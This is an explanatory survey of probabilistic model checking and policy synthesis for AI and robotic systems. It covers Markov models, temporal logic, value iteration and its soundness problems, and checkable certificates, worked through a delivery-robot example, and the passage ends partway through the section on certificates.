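# Formal verification and synthesis of AI systems under randomness and environmental uncertainty: what guarantees are achievable

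## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

Probabilistic model checking automatically computes how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model with explicit probabilities and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then works through the model's states and returns the probability that the requirement holds. Formal synthesis starts from the same kind of model and requirement and constructs a rule for choosing actions under which the requirement holds with a stated probability.

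*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest work on these methods to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers later applied the methods to Bluetooth devices, airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and then to robots. Chance affects how all these systems behave. For example, a radio message may get lost, a component may fail, or a person may step into a corridor. Model checking covers every run of the model, including rare ones that testing might miss because it only samples runs. But the result applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

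### Chance: Markov chains

The simplest model is the Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state in one step. The probabilities out of any state sum to 1 and depend only on the current state.

*Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone. In half an hour the drone covers 45 km in strong wind, 50 km in medium wind or 55 km in weak wind, each with probability 1/3. The states are the distances covered so far. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, so covering 45 km twice has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that produce it. Three paths leave the drone short of 100 km after an hour (45 then 45, 45 then 50, 50 then 45), so it falls short with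 probability 3/9 and covers at least 100 km with probability 2/3. The requirement "with probability at least 0.9, the drone covers at least 100 km in an hour" therefore fails in this model.

The drone model also treats the wind in the second half hour as independent of the wind in the first, but real wind tends to persist. A modeller who wants to capture this has to add the current wind to the state, which gives the chain more than nine states.

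### Choice: Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state one or more actions are available, and the action taken sets the probabilities of the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with a single action in every state. Its example of an MDP is a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Four faces of the die name a type of fruit, one moves the raven, and one shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. The MDP gives each face a probability of 1/6, but it gives no probability for which fruit a player picks after rolling a basket, because that is a choice.

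The running example here is a delivery robot at a junction, s0, which can take a short route or go round through a side corridor, s1:

| State | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | short | goal with probability 0.9, hazard with 0.1 |
| s0 | long | side corridor s1 with probability 1 |
| s1 | continue | goal with probability 0.5, back to s0 with 0.48, hazard with 0.02 |

Each action takes one step, and a run ends when the robot reaches the goal or enters the hazard.

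A policy is a rule that picks the action in each situation. The simplest policies are memoryless and assign one action to each state, such as "always short at s0". A policy may also take the history into account or pick at random. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Under "always short", the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Under "always long", the robot may return to s0 any number of times, so infinitely many paths lead to the goal and they can't all be listed.

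A deadline is one reason a policy may need memory, because the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain. With one step left, the robot can reach the goal from s0 only by the short route, but with ten steps left it also has time for the long one. An earlier book chapter by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, also titled *Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives another example, in which a robot on a six-cell grid has three steps to reach its target. In one cell, the best policy moves east if two steps remain and west if only one does.

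### Requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"), and a superscript sets a deadline in steps. Two versions matter most here, PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) and LTL (linear temporal logic). In PCTL, the formula

P≥0.99 [ F≤20 goal ]

reads: "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal within 20 steps". Without the superscript there is no deadline, and a run that reaches the goal after a million steps counts as a success. The formula P≥0.95 [ ¬hazard U goal ] reads: "with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches the goal, and it does not enter the hazard before then".

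An LTL formula describes a single run and contains no probabilities. For example, G (request → F delivery) means that whenever a request comes in, a delivery follows at some later point. A probability bound goes around the whole formula, so P≥0.99 [ G (request → F delivery) ] requires a run to have this property with probability at least 0.99. In PCTL, every temporal operator inside a probability bound applies directly to properties of states, which can include further probability bounds. PCTL can therefore express the requirement that, at all times, the robot's chance of reaching the charger within the next 100 steps is above 0.95. LTL cannot express this, because a single run does not show how likely its continuation was.

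Formulas are less ambiguous than English, but they are easy to get slightly wrong. Parker (2025), in the conference talk *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, gives the task "visit goal1 then goal2, without passing through hazard" and writes it as ¬hazard U (goal1 ∧ (F goal2)). That formula keeps the robot out of the hazard only until it reaches goal1, so a run that crosses the hazard on the way from goal1 to goal2 still satisfies it. The formula ¬hazard U (goal1 ∧ (¬hazard U goal2)) excludes such runs by adding a second "until". A model checker would compute a correct probability for either version, and only a person who knows the intended task can tell which one to use.

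### Verification takes the worst policy, synthesis looks for the best

In an MDP, the probability of reaching the goal depends on the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines two problems that account for this: verification, which is checking whether a requirement holds under every policy, and synthesis, which is finding one policy under which it holds. For a requirement of the form "with probability at least p", verification succeeds if the minimum probability over all policies is at least p, and synthesis succeeds if the maximum is. For "with probability at most p", which is the natural form for entering a hazard, verification succeeds if the maximum is at most p, and synthesis succeeds if the minimum is.

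The right reading depends on who makes the choices. If an attacker makes them, or an operating system that may run processes in any order, the engineer can't control them and needs a worst-case result. If the robot's own navigation software makes them, the engineer can program them and wants the best case, along with the policy that achieves it.

If the delivery robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, verification fails because the requirement has to hold under every policy, and "always short" achieves only 0.9. The requirement therefore can't be guaranteed if a human dispatcher with unknown habits picks the route. If the engineer picks it, another policy may still meet the requirement. Whether one does depends on how the probabilities add up around the loop between s0 and s1.

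Volk and colleagues computed that the orchard game lasts 20.88 to 22.34 rounds on average. The die is the same throughout, so the range comes entirely from the player's choices. The best policy wins with probability 0.63. A player who picks fruit by another rule can't count on that probability, just as a guarantee for a robot's policy no longer applies once the robot stops following it.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

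All the probabilities so far describe aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that accelerates with the same force many times and reaches a slightly different speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the system. For example, a car's mass is fixed, but we may know only that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, and better scales would narrow that range. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

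The same number can involve both randomness and a lack of knowledge. The 0.1 on the robot's short route describes randomness, meaning that one trip in ten ends in the hazard. We may also not know whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.13. In Badings's terms, a Markov chain with known probabilities is stochastic but not uncertain.

*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) points out that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty has to depend on the modelling context. If a robot has no camera in the side corridor, a person standing there is a random event in the model. If a camera is installed, the person's presence becomes something the robot can find out.

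Lack of knowledge matters because the assumption of exactly known probabilities "almost never holds in reality", as Badings said in an interview with Junges (2026), *Embracing Uncertainty in Verification and Control*. Even small errors can weaken a guarantee substantially. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36, the player's guaranteed chance of winning fell from 0.63 to 0.43. They note that this shift of 1/36 matters much more than the player's strategy.

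A worst-case approach requires the specification to hold for every value in the permitted range. Another approach is to put a probability distribution over the possible values and cover, say, 99% of it. Badings considers the worst-case approach the better fit where little or no risk is acceptable, though its answers are more conservative. It also needs less information, because choosing a distribution over the car's mass requires some evidence about which masses are more likely. Without such evidence, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for assuming a distribution.

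### The general form of a guarantee

Every guarantee in this field is a version of one sentence:

*In model M, under assumptions A, requirement R holds with probability at least p (and, where the result depends on data, with confidence c).*

For the robot, M is the table above together with a policy. R might be "reach the goal without entering the hazard". The assumptions are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the calculation. The probabilities in the table must be right. The robot must correctly detect whether it is at s0 or s1, and its motors must carry out the action specified by the policy. The table must not leave out anything that happens, such as a fire door closing across the corridor.

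The probability p applies to runs of the system. A guarantee with p = 0.99 allows an average of up to ten failures in a thousand deliveries, without identifying which deliveries will fail. Whether that is safe depends on the hazard. Preventing injuries to pedestrians requires a much higher p than preventing scuffed walls, and the right value can't be calculated from the model.

The number c measures how reliably the method produces a true bound from data. Suppose engineers do not know the risk of the short route, so they send the robot down it 1,000 times and count 100 trips that end in the hazard, an observed success rate of 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound that Parker uses for this purpose, gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.043 at 95% confidence. The engineers can then state with confidence 0.95 that the short route succeeds with probability at least 0.857.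 The 0.857 is a bound on the robot's chance of success, while the 0.95 describes the procedure used to get that bound. If many teams each ran their own 1,000 trips and did the same calculation, we would expect at least 95% of them to get a true bound. More trips would bring the bound closer to the real success rate but would not make the route safer.

Parker cautions that the whole approach assumes the model is accurate. Checking that assumption is a separate task, called validation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), by Peper, Miao and colleagues, addresses systems that steer by camera. It combines verification, which produces the safety guarantee, with validation, which measures how far that guarantee applies to the real world.

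The early algorithms took a great deal for granted, and the history of the field is largely one of researchers giving up those assumptions:

| From | Assumption that researchers gave up | What changes in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Exact calculation over all states | p comes with a numerical error, or sampling adds a confidence c |
| 2009 | A finished system to check | Synthesis supplies the policy, and the guarantee covers that policy |
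| 2012 | Known probabilities | M becomes a set of models, and p must hold for all of them |
| 2015 | Perfect sensing | The policy has to work from noisy observations |
| 2018 | A policy settled in advance | A shield, computed from M, blocks risky actions while the system learns |
| 2019 | Finitely many states, known noise | A finite model stands in for continuous motion, and samples of the noise add c |
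| 2022 | Hand-written components | A includes error rates for learned perception |
| 2023 | A narrow, well-understood setting | In proposals for powerful AI, M becomes a model of the world |
| 2025 | A system whose states an engineer can list | M has to describe an agent built on a language model |

Giving up an assumption usually lowers the probability p that can be guaranteed. Badings shows this on a chain of six states that reaches its target with probability 0.485. Merging similar states leaves four, but some of the merged states had different probabilities of moving on to the target, so the smaller model can only give a range for that step, 0.6 to 0.7. Taking the worst value throughout yields 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The smaller model is a sound abstraction, meaning that it includes all the behaviour of the original, so the original must also reach its target with probability at least 0.45.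 This bound is less precise than 0.485, and a six-state chain doesn't need it, but abstraction is often what makes the calculation possible for a system such as a drone, whose position can take infinitely many values.

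## Algorithms for systems with known probabilities (1985–2000)

Computer scientists first wanted these methods for randomised distributed algorithms, in which several processes run side by side and toss coins. Suppose two identical devices share a radio channel and both have a message to send. If they follow the same fixed rule, they transmit at the same time and their messages always collide. If each device tosses a coin in every round and transmits only on heads, there is a 1/2 probability in each round that exactly one transmits and its message gets through. The probability that no message has got through after n rounds is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0. *Probabilistic verification* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1993) points out that randomness can solve problems that deterministic programs can't.

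Because the devices could toss the same face forever, some runs may never succeed, but the algorithm succeeds with probability 1. Proving this is harder when the processes run at different speeds, in an order that the designer doesn't control. The conference paper *Concurrent probabilistic program or how to schedule if you must* presents ways to compute the worst-case probability that such a program terminates under fair scheduling, in which no process waits forever for its turn. In the terms used here, the program is an MDP, each way of scheduling the processes is a policy, and the algorithm is correct if the minimum probability over the fair policies is 1.

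Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985) extended the question from termination to any requirement in linear temporal logic. The running time was triply exponential in the length of the formula, and 2^(2^(2^n)) is already about 10^77 for n = 3. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's *Verifying Temporal Properties of Finite State Probabilistic Programs* (1988) gave much faster algorithms, and their journal article *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995) also proved limits on any further improvement.

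Most of this work addressed only whether a requirement holds with probability 1. Hansson and Jonsson (1994) introduced PCTL, whose formulas can express probability bounds and deadlines, and gave an algorithm for checking them on Markov chains. *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) extended the method to systems that combine random outcomes with nondeterministic choices, as in the delivery robot problem.

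### Graph analysis: probability 0 and probability 1

The algorithm first finds the states from which the robot reaches the goal with probability exactly 0 or 1. This step requires no arithmetic because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe how to find the states from which even the best policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. The procedure starts with a set containing only the goal and repeatedly adds every state that has an action with some chance of leading into the set. When the set stops growing, the states left outside it are those with probability 0. For the robot, the procedure adds s0 and s1 but never the hazard, so the hazard's value is 0.

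To find the states from which the robot can reach the goal with probability 1, the algorithm eliminates the others. It keeps a state only if some action there is certain to keep the robot among the remaining states and can also bring it closer to the goal. It removes the side corridor s1 because the only action there may lead to the hazard. It then removes the junction s0, since the short route may lead to the hazard and the long one leads to s1, which leaves the goal as the only state with value 1.

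This kind of analysis is enough for a requirement that must hold with probability 1. If the radio devices' coins landed heads only 30% of the time, exactly one device would transmit with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 in each round, and a message would still get through eventually with probability 1. The earliest guarantees therefore didn't depend on exact probabilities, as long as the model was right about which transitions were possible, whereas guarantees with a bound such as 0.95 do.

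### The fixed-point equation

The values at s0 and s1 lie strictly between 0 and 1, so they have to be calculated. Let x₀ and x₁ be the highest probabilities of reaching the goal from s0 and s1. From s1 the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.5, returns to s0 with probability 0.48 and enters the hazard with probability 0.02. From s0 it takes the better of the two routes. So:

x₁ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.48 × x₀ + 0.02 × 0

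x₀ = max(0.9, x₁)

The general rule has the same form. The value of a state is the largest value that any action offers, and the value of an action is the average of the next states' values, weighted by their probabilities:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. This is a fixed-point equation, meaning that putting the correct values into the right-hand side gives the same values back. Replacing max with min gives the lowest probability instead of the highest.

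The robot's equations are small enough to solve by hand. If the long route is best, then x₀ = x₁, so x₀ = 0.5 + 0.48x₀ and x₀ = 0.5/0.52 = 25/26, or about 0.9615. This exceeds the short route's 0.9, so the long route is best. The policy "always long" meets the requirement of 0.95 that "always short" fails. Each trip through the side corridor carries a risk of 0.02, and the robot makes 1.92 such trips on average, so its total risk is about 0.038.

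The safer policy is slower, taking about 3.85 steps on average, while the short route takes one. Each trip takes two steps and leads back to the junction with probability 0.48, so the average duration T satisfies T = 2 + 0.48T.

"Always long" is a memoryless policy, and the robot needs nothing more elaborate for reaching a goal without a deadline. Every visit to s0 offers the same actions with the same probabilities, so an action that is best on the first visit is still best on the fifth. Choosing randomly between two actions doesn't help either, because it yields an average of their values, which can't exceed the larger one. So there is always an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. The robot has only two such policies, but a model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100, too many to try one by one.

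If the robot could also wait at s0, the equation there would become x₀ = max(0.9, x₁, x₀). Then x₀ = 1 with x₁ = 0.98 would also be a solution, although no policy achieves those values. The correct values are the smallest solution. Waiting for one step also looks as good as leaving, because the robot's chances afterwards are the same, but a robot that always waits never arrives. Forejt and colleagues therefore replace an action only when another is strictly better.

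### Value iteration and linear programming

Real models have too many equations to solve by hand. Value iteration solves them by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, puts these values into the right-hand side of the equation, and uses the results as the values for the next round. For the robot:

| Round | s0 | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
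| 2 | 0.9 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Limit | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |

The value in round n is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps, so the table can also be used for problems with deadlines. Within three steps, the robot can reach the goal with probability at most 0.932. To do so, it takes the long route first, then the short route if it returns to s0 with one step left. It needs seven steps to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95.

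The value of s0 doesn't change between rounds 1 and 2 because the new value of s1 has not reached it yet, but it is still 0.06 below the answer. Someone who watched only s0 and stopped there would report 0.9 and choose the short route. Watching every state avoids this mistake, because s1 jumps from 0.5 to 0.932 in the same round. But small changes in every state still don't prove that the values are close to the answer, a problem that later tools had to deal with.

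The order of updates also matters in the Gauss-Seidel variant, which uses each new value as soon as it is computed. If the algorithm updates s1 first and then uses the result for s0, the pairs are (0.9, 0.5), (0.932, 0.932), (0.947, 0.947), and the value at s0 no longer pauses.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints, gives the exact answer. The robot's values are the solution of this problem:

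minimise x₀ + x₁, subject to x₀ ≥ 0.9, x₀ ≥ x₁ and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.48x₀

The constraints require each state's value to be at least as high as the value of every action available there. Values that satisfy all the constraints can be too high but never too low, so the smallest ones are correct. Here the correct value is 25/26 for both states.

A third method, policy iteration, improves a policy instead of a list of values. It starts with "always short", which gives 0.9 at s0 and 0.932 at s1. Going to s1 gives more than 0.9, so it switches to "always long". This gives 0.9615 at both states, and no further switch improves it.

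In practice, value iteration handles much larger models than linear programming. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their timing comparison because it couldn't handle models of 166,000 to 1.9 million states. Value iteration's running time varied widely: one calculation on a consensus protocol with 166,016 states took 90,861 rounds and more than ten minutes, while another on a network protocol with nearly nine times as many states took 59 rounds and a quarter of a second. Gauss-Seidel halved the number of rounds for the consensus protocol.

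### Nested requirements

When a PCTL formula has one probability bound inside another, the algorithm works from the inside out. It finds all the states that satisfy the innermost part, labels them, and then treats the label like any other property of a state.

The formula P≥0.9 [ X P≥0.93 [ F goal ] ] holds in a state if, under every policy, the next state satisfies the inner formula with probability at least 0.9. The algorithm first labels the states that satisfy the inner formula, which are those from which every policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.93. The lowest probability under any policy is 0.9 from s0 and 0.932 from s1, so it labels s1 and the goal but not s0. From s0, the short route leads to a labelled state with probability 0.9 and the long route with probability 1, so s0 satisfies the whole formula.

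To handle an "until" requirement such as ¬hazard U goal, the algorithm first turns every state that violates the condition to the left of U into a dead end, then solves the ordinary problem of reaching the goal.

### Multiplying the model by an automaton

Linear temporal logic requires a different method, because the right action may depend on what the robot has already done. Suppose the robot must visit room A, then room B, and never enter the hazard, which is written F (A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬hazard. From a hall, it can head for A, which it reaches with probability 0.95, or for B, which it reaches with probability 0.98. If it fails to reach the room it heads for, it ends up in the hazard. From A it returns safely to the hall, and from B it can return or stay.

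If the robot always makes the same choice in the hall, it never completes this mission. It has to go to A first and to B afterwards, so it needs to remember whether it has been to A. An automaton provides this memory. It is a small machine that reads the labels of the states the robot passes through and keeps track of progress:

| Automaton state | Meaning | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | A not yet visited | to q1 at A, to q3 at the hazard |
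| q1 | A visited, B still to come | to q2 at B, to q3 at the hazard |
| q2 | both visited in order | to q3 at the hazard |
| q3 | hazard entered | none |

The algorithm then combines the model and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair, such as (hall, q0) or (hall, q1), that records the robot's location and its progress. Four places and four automaton states give 16 pairs, of which eight can occur. The probabilities come from the original model, and the automaton's state updates as the robot moves.

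In the product, a memoryless policy is again enough. At (hall, q0) the robot heads for A, and at (hall, q1) it heads for B. Once it reaches (B, q2), it can avoid the hazard by staying there forever. The problem is therefore reduced to reaching that state, which the robot does with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. The real robot carries out this policy by tracking the automaton's current state and using it to choose between A and B in the hall.

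Some requirements, such as "every request leads to a delivery", have no final stage. The automaton for this requirement switches between "nothing outstanding" and "request outstanding", and a run satisfies the requirement if the automaton is in "nothing outstanding" infinitely often. The algorithm looks for end components, which are parts of the product that the robot can choose never to leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. It keeps those in which the robot can satisfy the requirement and computes the highest probability of reaching one of them.

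### What the calculation costs

The automaton for the robot's mission has four states, but a complicated formula can require a far larger one. The standard translation produces a nondeterministic automaton whose size can be exponential in the length of the formula. Nondeterminism doesn't work in the product, because the right choice of transition may depend on chance events that have not happened yet. Making the automaton deterministic can make its size doubly exponential.

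For Markov chains, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoided the second exponential. They remove the temporal operators from the formula one at a time, starting with the innermost, and split each undecided state of the chain into two copies, one from which the removed part of the formula will come true and one from which it won't. Under "always long", for example, the robot's chain gets one copy of s1 from which it will reach the goal. From that copy, the probability of going straight to the goal is 0.5/0.9615 = 0.52, the probability of returning to s0 is still 0.48, and the hazard is impossible. Each split at most doubles the chain, so the total growth is a single exponential. In an MDP, these adjusted probabilities would depend on choices the robot has yet to make, so they used an automaton instead.

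The costs below combine their results with those that Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, list for PCTL:

| Model | Logic | Growth with the number of states | Growth with the length of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | PCTL | polynomial | linear |
| MDP | PCTL | polynomial | linear |
| Markov chain | LTL | polynomial | exponential |
| MDP | LTL | polynomial | doubly exponential |

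Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that the double exponential running time for MDPs is unavoidable in the worst case, even when checking only whether the requirement holds with probability 1. They also observed that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so the polynomial growth with the number of states matters more in practice. But a model of several interacting components can have a huge number of states, and this became the main obstacle for later tools.

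### An exact answer about a known model

By the end of the 1990s, an engineer who could specify a finite model with all its probabilities could compute an exact answer about it, at least in principle. For the robot, the guarantee is that "always long" reaches the goal with probability 25/26 in the model given by the table. The guarantee has no confidence level c because the calculation uses no data.

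Wrong entries in the table can even make the algorithm select the worse policy. Suppose the true risk in the side corridor is 0.06 instead of 0.02, and the robot returns to s0 with probability 0.44 instead of 0.48. "Always long" then succeeds with probability 0.5/0.56 = 0.893, which is below both the required 0.95 and the short route's 0.9.

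## Automatic tools, numerical errors and sampling (from 2000)

An engineer can solve a model with four states by hand, but not one with a million. From about 2000, researchers built the algorithms into general-purpose programs, of which the most prominent today are PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset. In PRISM's modelling language, which several other tools also read, the delivery robot looks like this:

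```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 = junction, 1 = side corridor, 2 = goal, 3 = hazard
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [short]    s=0 -> 0.9 : (s'=2) + 0.1 : (s'=3);
  [long]     s=0 -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [continue] s=1 -> 0.5 : (s'=2) + 0.48 : (s'=0) + 0.02 : (s'=3);
  [done]     s>1 -> 1 : true;
endmodule
label "goal" = (s=2);
```

Each line that starts with square brackets gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the probability of each outcome. The symbol s' stands for the value of s after the step. To get the highest probability of reaching the goal, the engineer enters the query Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]. The tool generates every reachable state, runs the graph analysis, solves the equations and returns 0.9615. On request it also returns the policy, here "always long".

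A person still has to write the model and the requirement, and decide what each state records. For the orchard game, Volk and colleagues recorded the fruit left on each tree, the raven's position and the latest roll of the die. They left out the number of players, which makes no difference because the players cooperate. The modeller must also keep the model finite, since a counter with no upper limit would make the tool generate new states forever.

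The policy may also need simplifying. The tool returns it as a list of states and actions, which is too long to read for the orchard model's 22,469 states. Volk and colleagues converted the list into a decision tree, but the tree had 15 layers. They then supplied tests that compare the amounts of fruit left, and a search lasting under a minute found a small tree that picks whichever fruit has the most pieces left.

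For a long time the tools had no efficient way to exchange the models they generate. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduced a file format that PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset can all read and write. An engineer can use it to solve one model in two tools and compare the answers. If the answers disagree, one of the tools has a bug, but the comparison wouldn't catch a mistake in the model itself.

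### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent robots with four states each have 4^10 joint states, or about a million, and twenty have about 10^12. Adding a variable to a single robot, such as its battery level, also multiplies the number of states. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga note in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) that modern tools slow down significantly once a model no longer fits in memory.

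Decision diagrams make the stored model smaller. A decision diagram represents a set of states, or a table of probabilities, as a graph of yes-or-no tests on the model's variables. It keeps one copy of any part that repeats and leaves out tests that make no difference. If each of twenty robots is either charging or working, more than half a million joint states have robot 1 charging, but a diagram can describe them all with a single test. For the orchard game, Storm stores 44,954 transitions in a diagram of 946 nodes. The saving depends on regularity, so there may be none if the model's probabilities follow no pattern.

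Minimisation merges states that behave identically. Two states can merge if they have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states, a relation called bisimulation. If the robot's building had two side corridors with the same probabilities, the model would need only one of them. Merging bisimilar states leaves the probability of every LTL formula unchanged. Minimisation removes 95% of the states in the orchard game, where the four types of fruit are interchangeable.

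Matsumoto and colleagues point out that states in realistic models are often not exactly alike, so this method may merge very few. Their method can remove more states because it preserves the probability of only one chosen requirement. For example, if the requirement is that every request leads to a later delivery, its automaton ends up in the same state after "request, then delivery" as after "delivery" alone. A two-step path with those labels can therefore become a single step whose probability is the product of the original two. In a six-state example with no bisimilar states, this removes two states. On benchmark models the method ran up to 18 times faster than Storm alone, but it works only for Markov chains.

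If these exact methods don't shrink the model enough, an engineer can use a sound abstraction, which gives a bound instead of an exact probability. Compositional reasoning also gives a bound, but avoids building the joint model. Suppose a robot has to pass through an automatic door, and each has a model with 1,000 states, so the joint model could have a million. The engineer first shows that the door fails with probability at most 0.01, whatever the robot does. A separate check shows that the robot fails with probability at most 0.04 if the door always works. The whole system therefore fails with probability at most 0.05, and neither check needs more than 1,000 states. The hard part is finding an assumption, such as "the door always works", that is simple enough to check and strong enough to be useful.

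### Bluetooth discovery and Herman's ring

Before two Bluetooth devices can connect, one has to find the other. Parker describes a PRISM study of this process, in which the devices have separate 28-bit clocks, hop between 32 radio frequencies in a pseudo-random order and wait for random periods to avoid collisions. The time discovery takes depends on which of 17,179,869,184 possible configurations the devices start in. Simulating each configuration once, at a thousand per second, would take more than six months, and a single run of each would give little information about a random process.

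PRISM covered them all using decision diagrams, and computed the worst-case expected time and the worst-case probability of discovery. The results exposed flaws in an earlier, simpler analysis done with formulas. Kwiatkowska and colleagues add that the study built several models, each with more than 10^10 states, to compare protocol variants and test the modelling assumptions. The models were regular enough for decision diagrams to work well, so the study doesn't show that tools can handle every model of that size.

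Herman's self-stabilisation algorithm (1990) lets identical processes in a ring agree on a leader. Some processes start with a token. In each round, every process with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it or pass it to the right. If two tokens end up at the same process, both disappear. If the ring starts with an odd number of tokens, eventually only one is left, and the process holding it is the leader.

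With three processes and three tokens, there is a 2/8 probability that all three keep their tokens or all three pass them on, in which case nothing changes. Any other outcome leaves one token. The algorithm therefore finishes with probability 3/4 in each round and takes 4/3 rounds on average. Larger rings have far more cases. McIver and Morgan conjectured in 2005 that, for a ring of any size, the starting configuration that takes longest on average has exactly three tokens. They used PRISM to confirm this for particular ring sizes, but a model checker can't check infinitely many sizes, and mathematicians took more than ten years to find a general proof.

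### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the correct probabilities from below and usually stops when no value changes by more than a small amount, such as 10⁻⁶. But the remaining small changes can add up to a large error. Suppose a robot is stuck in mud, and each second it gets free with probability 0.0000005 and breaks down with the same probability. The two outcomes are equally likely, so it eventually gets free with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration, however, raises the robot's value only from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is below 10⁻⁶, so the algorithm stops and returns a probability of almost zero.

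In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) found such an error in PRISM and Storm. On a five-state MDP with a correct answer of 0.75, both tools returned 0.7248 at a precision setting of 10⁻⁶. A setting of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but nothing in the output showed how far off either number was. The error is most dangerous when the query is for the probability of entering a hazard, because a value that is too low understates the risk.

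Haddad and Monmege proposed a solution that runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits two groups with discovering it independently, and notes that until about a decade earlier popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop. In this method, interval iteration, the upper values start at 1 everywhere except in states that can't reach the goal. For the delivery robot at s0:

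| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| 7 | 0.955 | 0.966 |

The correct value always lies between the lower and upper values. After seven rounds the lower value is above 0.95, which proves that some policy meets the robot's requirement, even though the correct value is still unknown.

If the robot can also wait at s0, the equations have a false solution in which s0 has the value 1, and the upper values never fall below it. To prevent this, the algorithm first merges each end component, such as s0 with its waiting action, into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

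Interval iteration can be slow. It needed about 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's five-state example. Their own method, sound value iteration, computes for each state the probability of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. For the robot in the mud, these are 0.0000005 and 0.999999 after one step, so the share of decided runs that reached the goal is 0.0000005/0.000001 = 0.5. In the undecided runs, the robot is in the same state as before, so the same share applies to them, and the method gets the exact answer of 0.5 after one step. In a model with many undecided states, the share differs from state to state, and the smallest and largest shares give a lower and an upper bound. On practical benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

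Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests it. For the delivery robot, if the guess is 0.97 at both s0 and s1, the right-hand side of the equations gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.97 = 0.9656 at s1 and max(0.9, 0.97) = 0.97 at s0. Neither value has risen, so the guess satisfies the constraints of the linear program for this problem and can't be too low. If a value had risen, the algorithm would have continued iterating and guessed again. The extra work can be small. Volk and colleagues timed optimistic value iteration at 0.018 seconds on the orchard game, compared with 0.015 for ordinary value iteration and 0.24 for policy iteration.

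### Answers that others can check

A sound algorithm can still return a wrong answer if the program that runs it has a bug. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list three other sources of error: unsound algorithms, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and faults in outside software such as linear programming solvers. They propose that the model checker produce a certificate, a short proof that a much simpler program can check.

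For an upper bound, the certificate is a list of values, such as 0.97 at s0 and s1, that passes the test used in optimistic value iteration. The checker applies the equations once to each state, regardless of how the model checker found the values.

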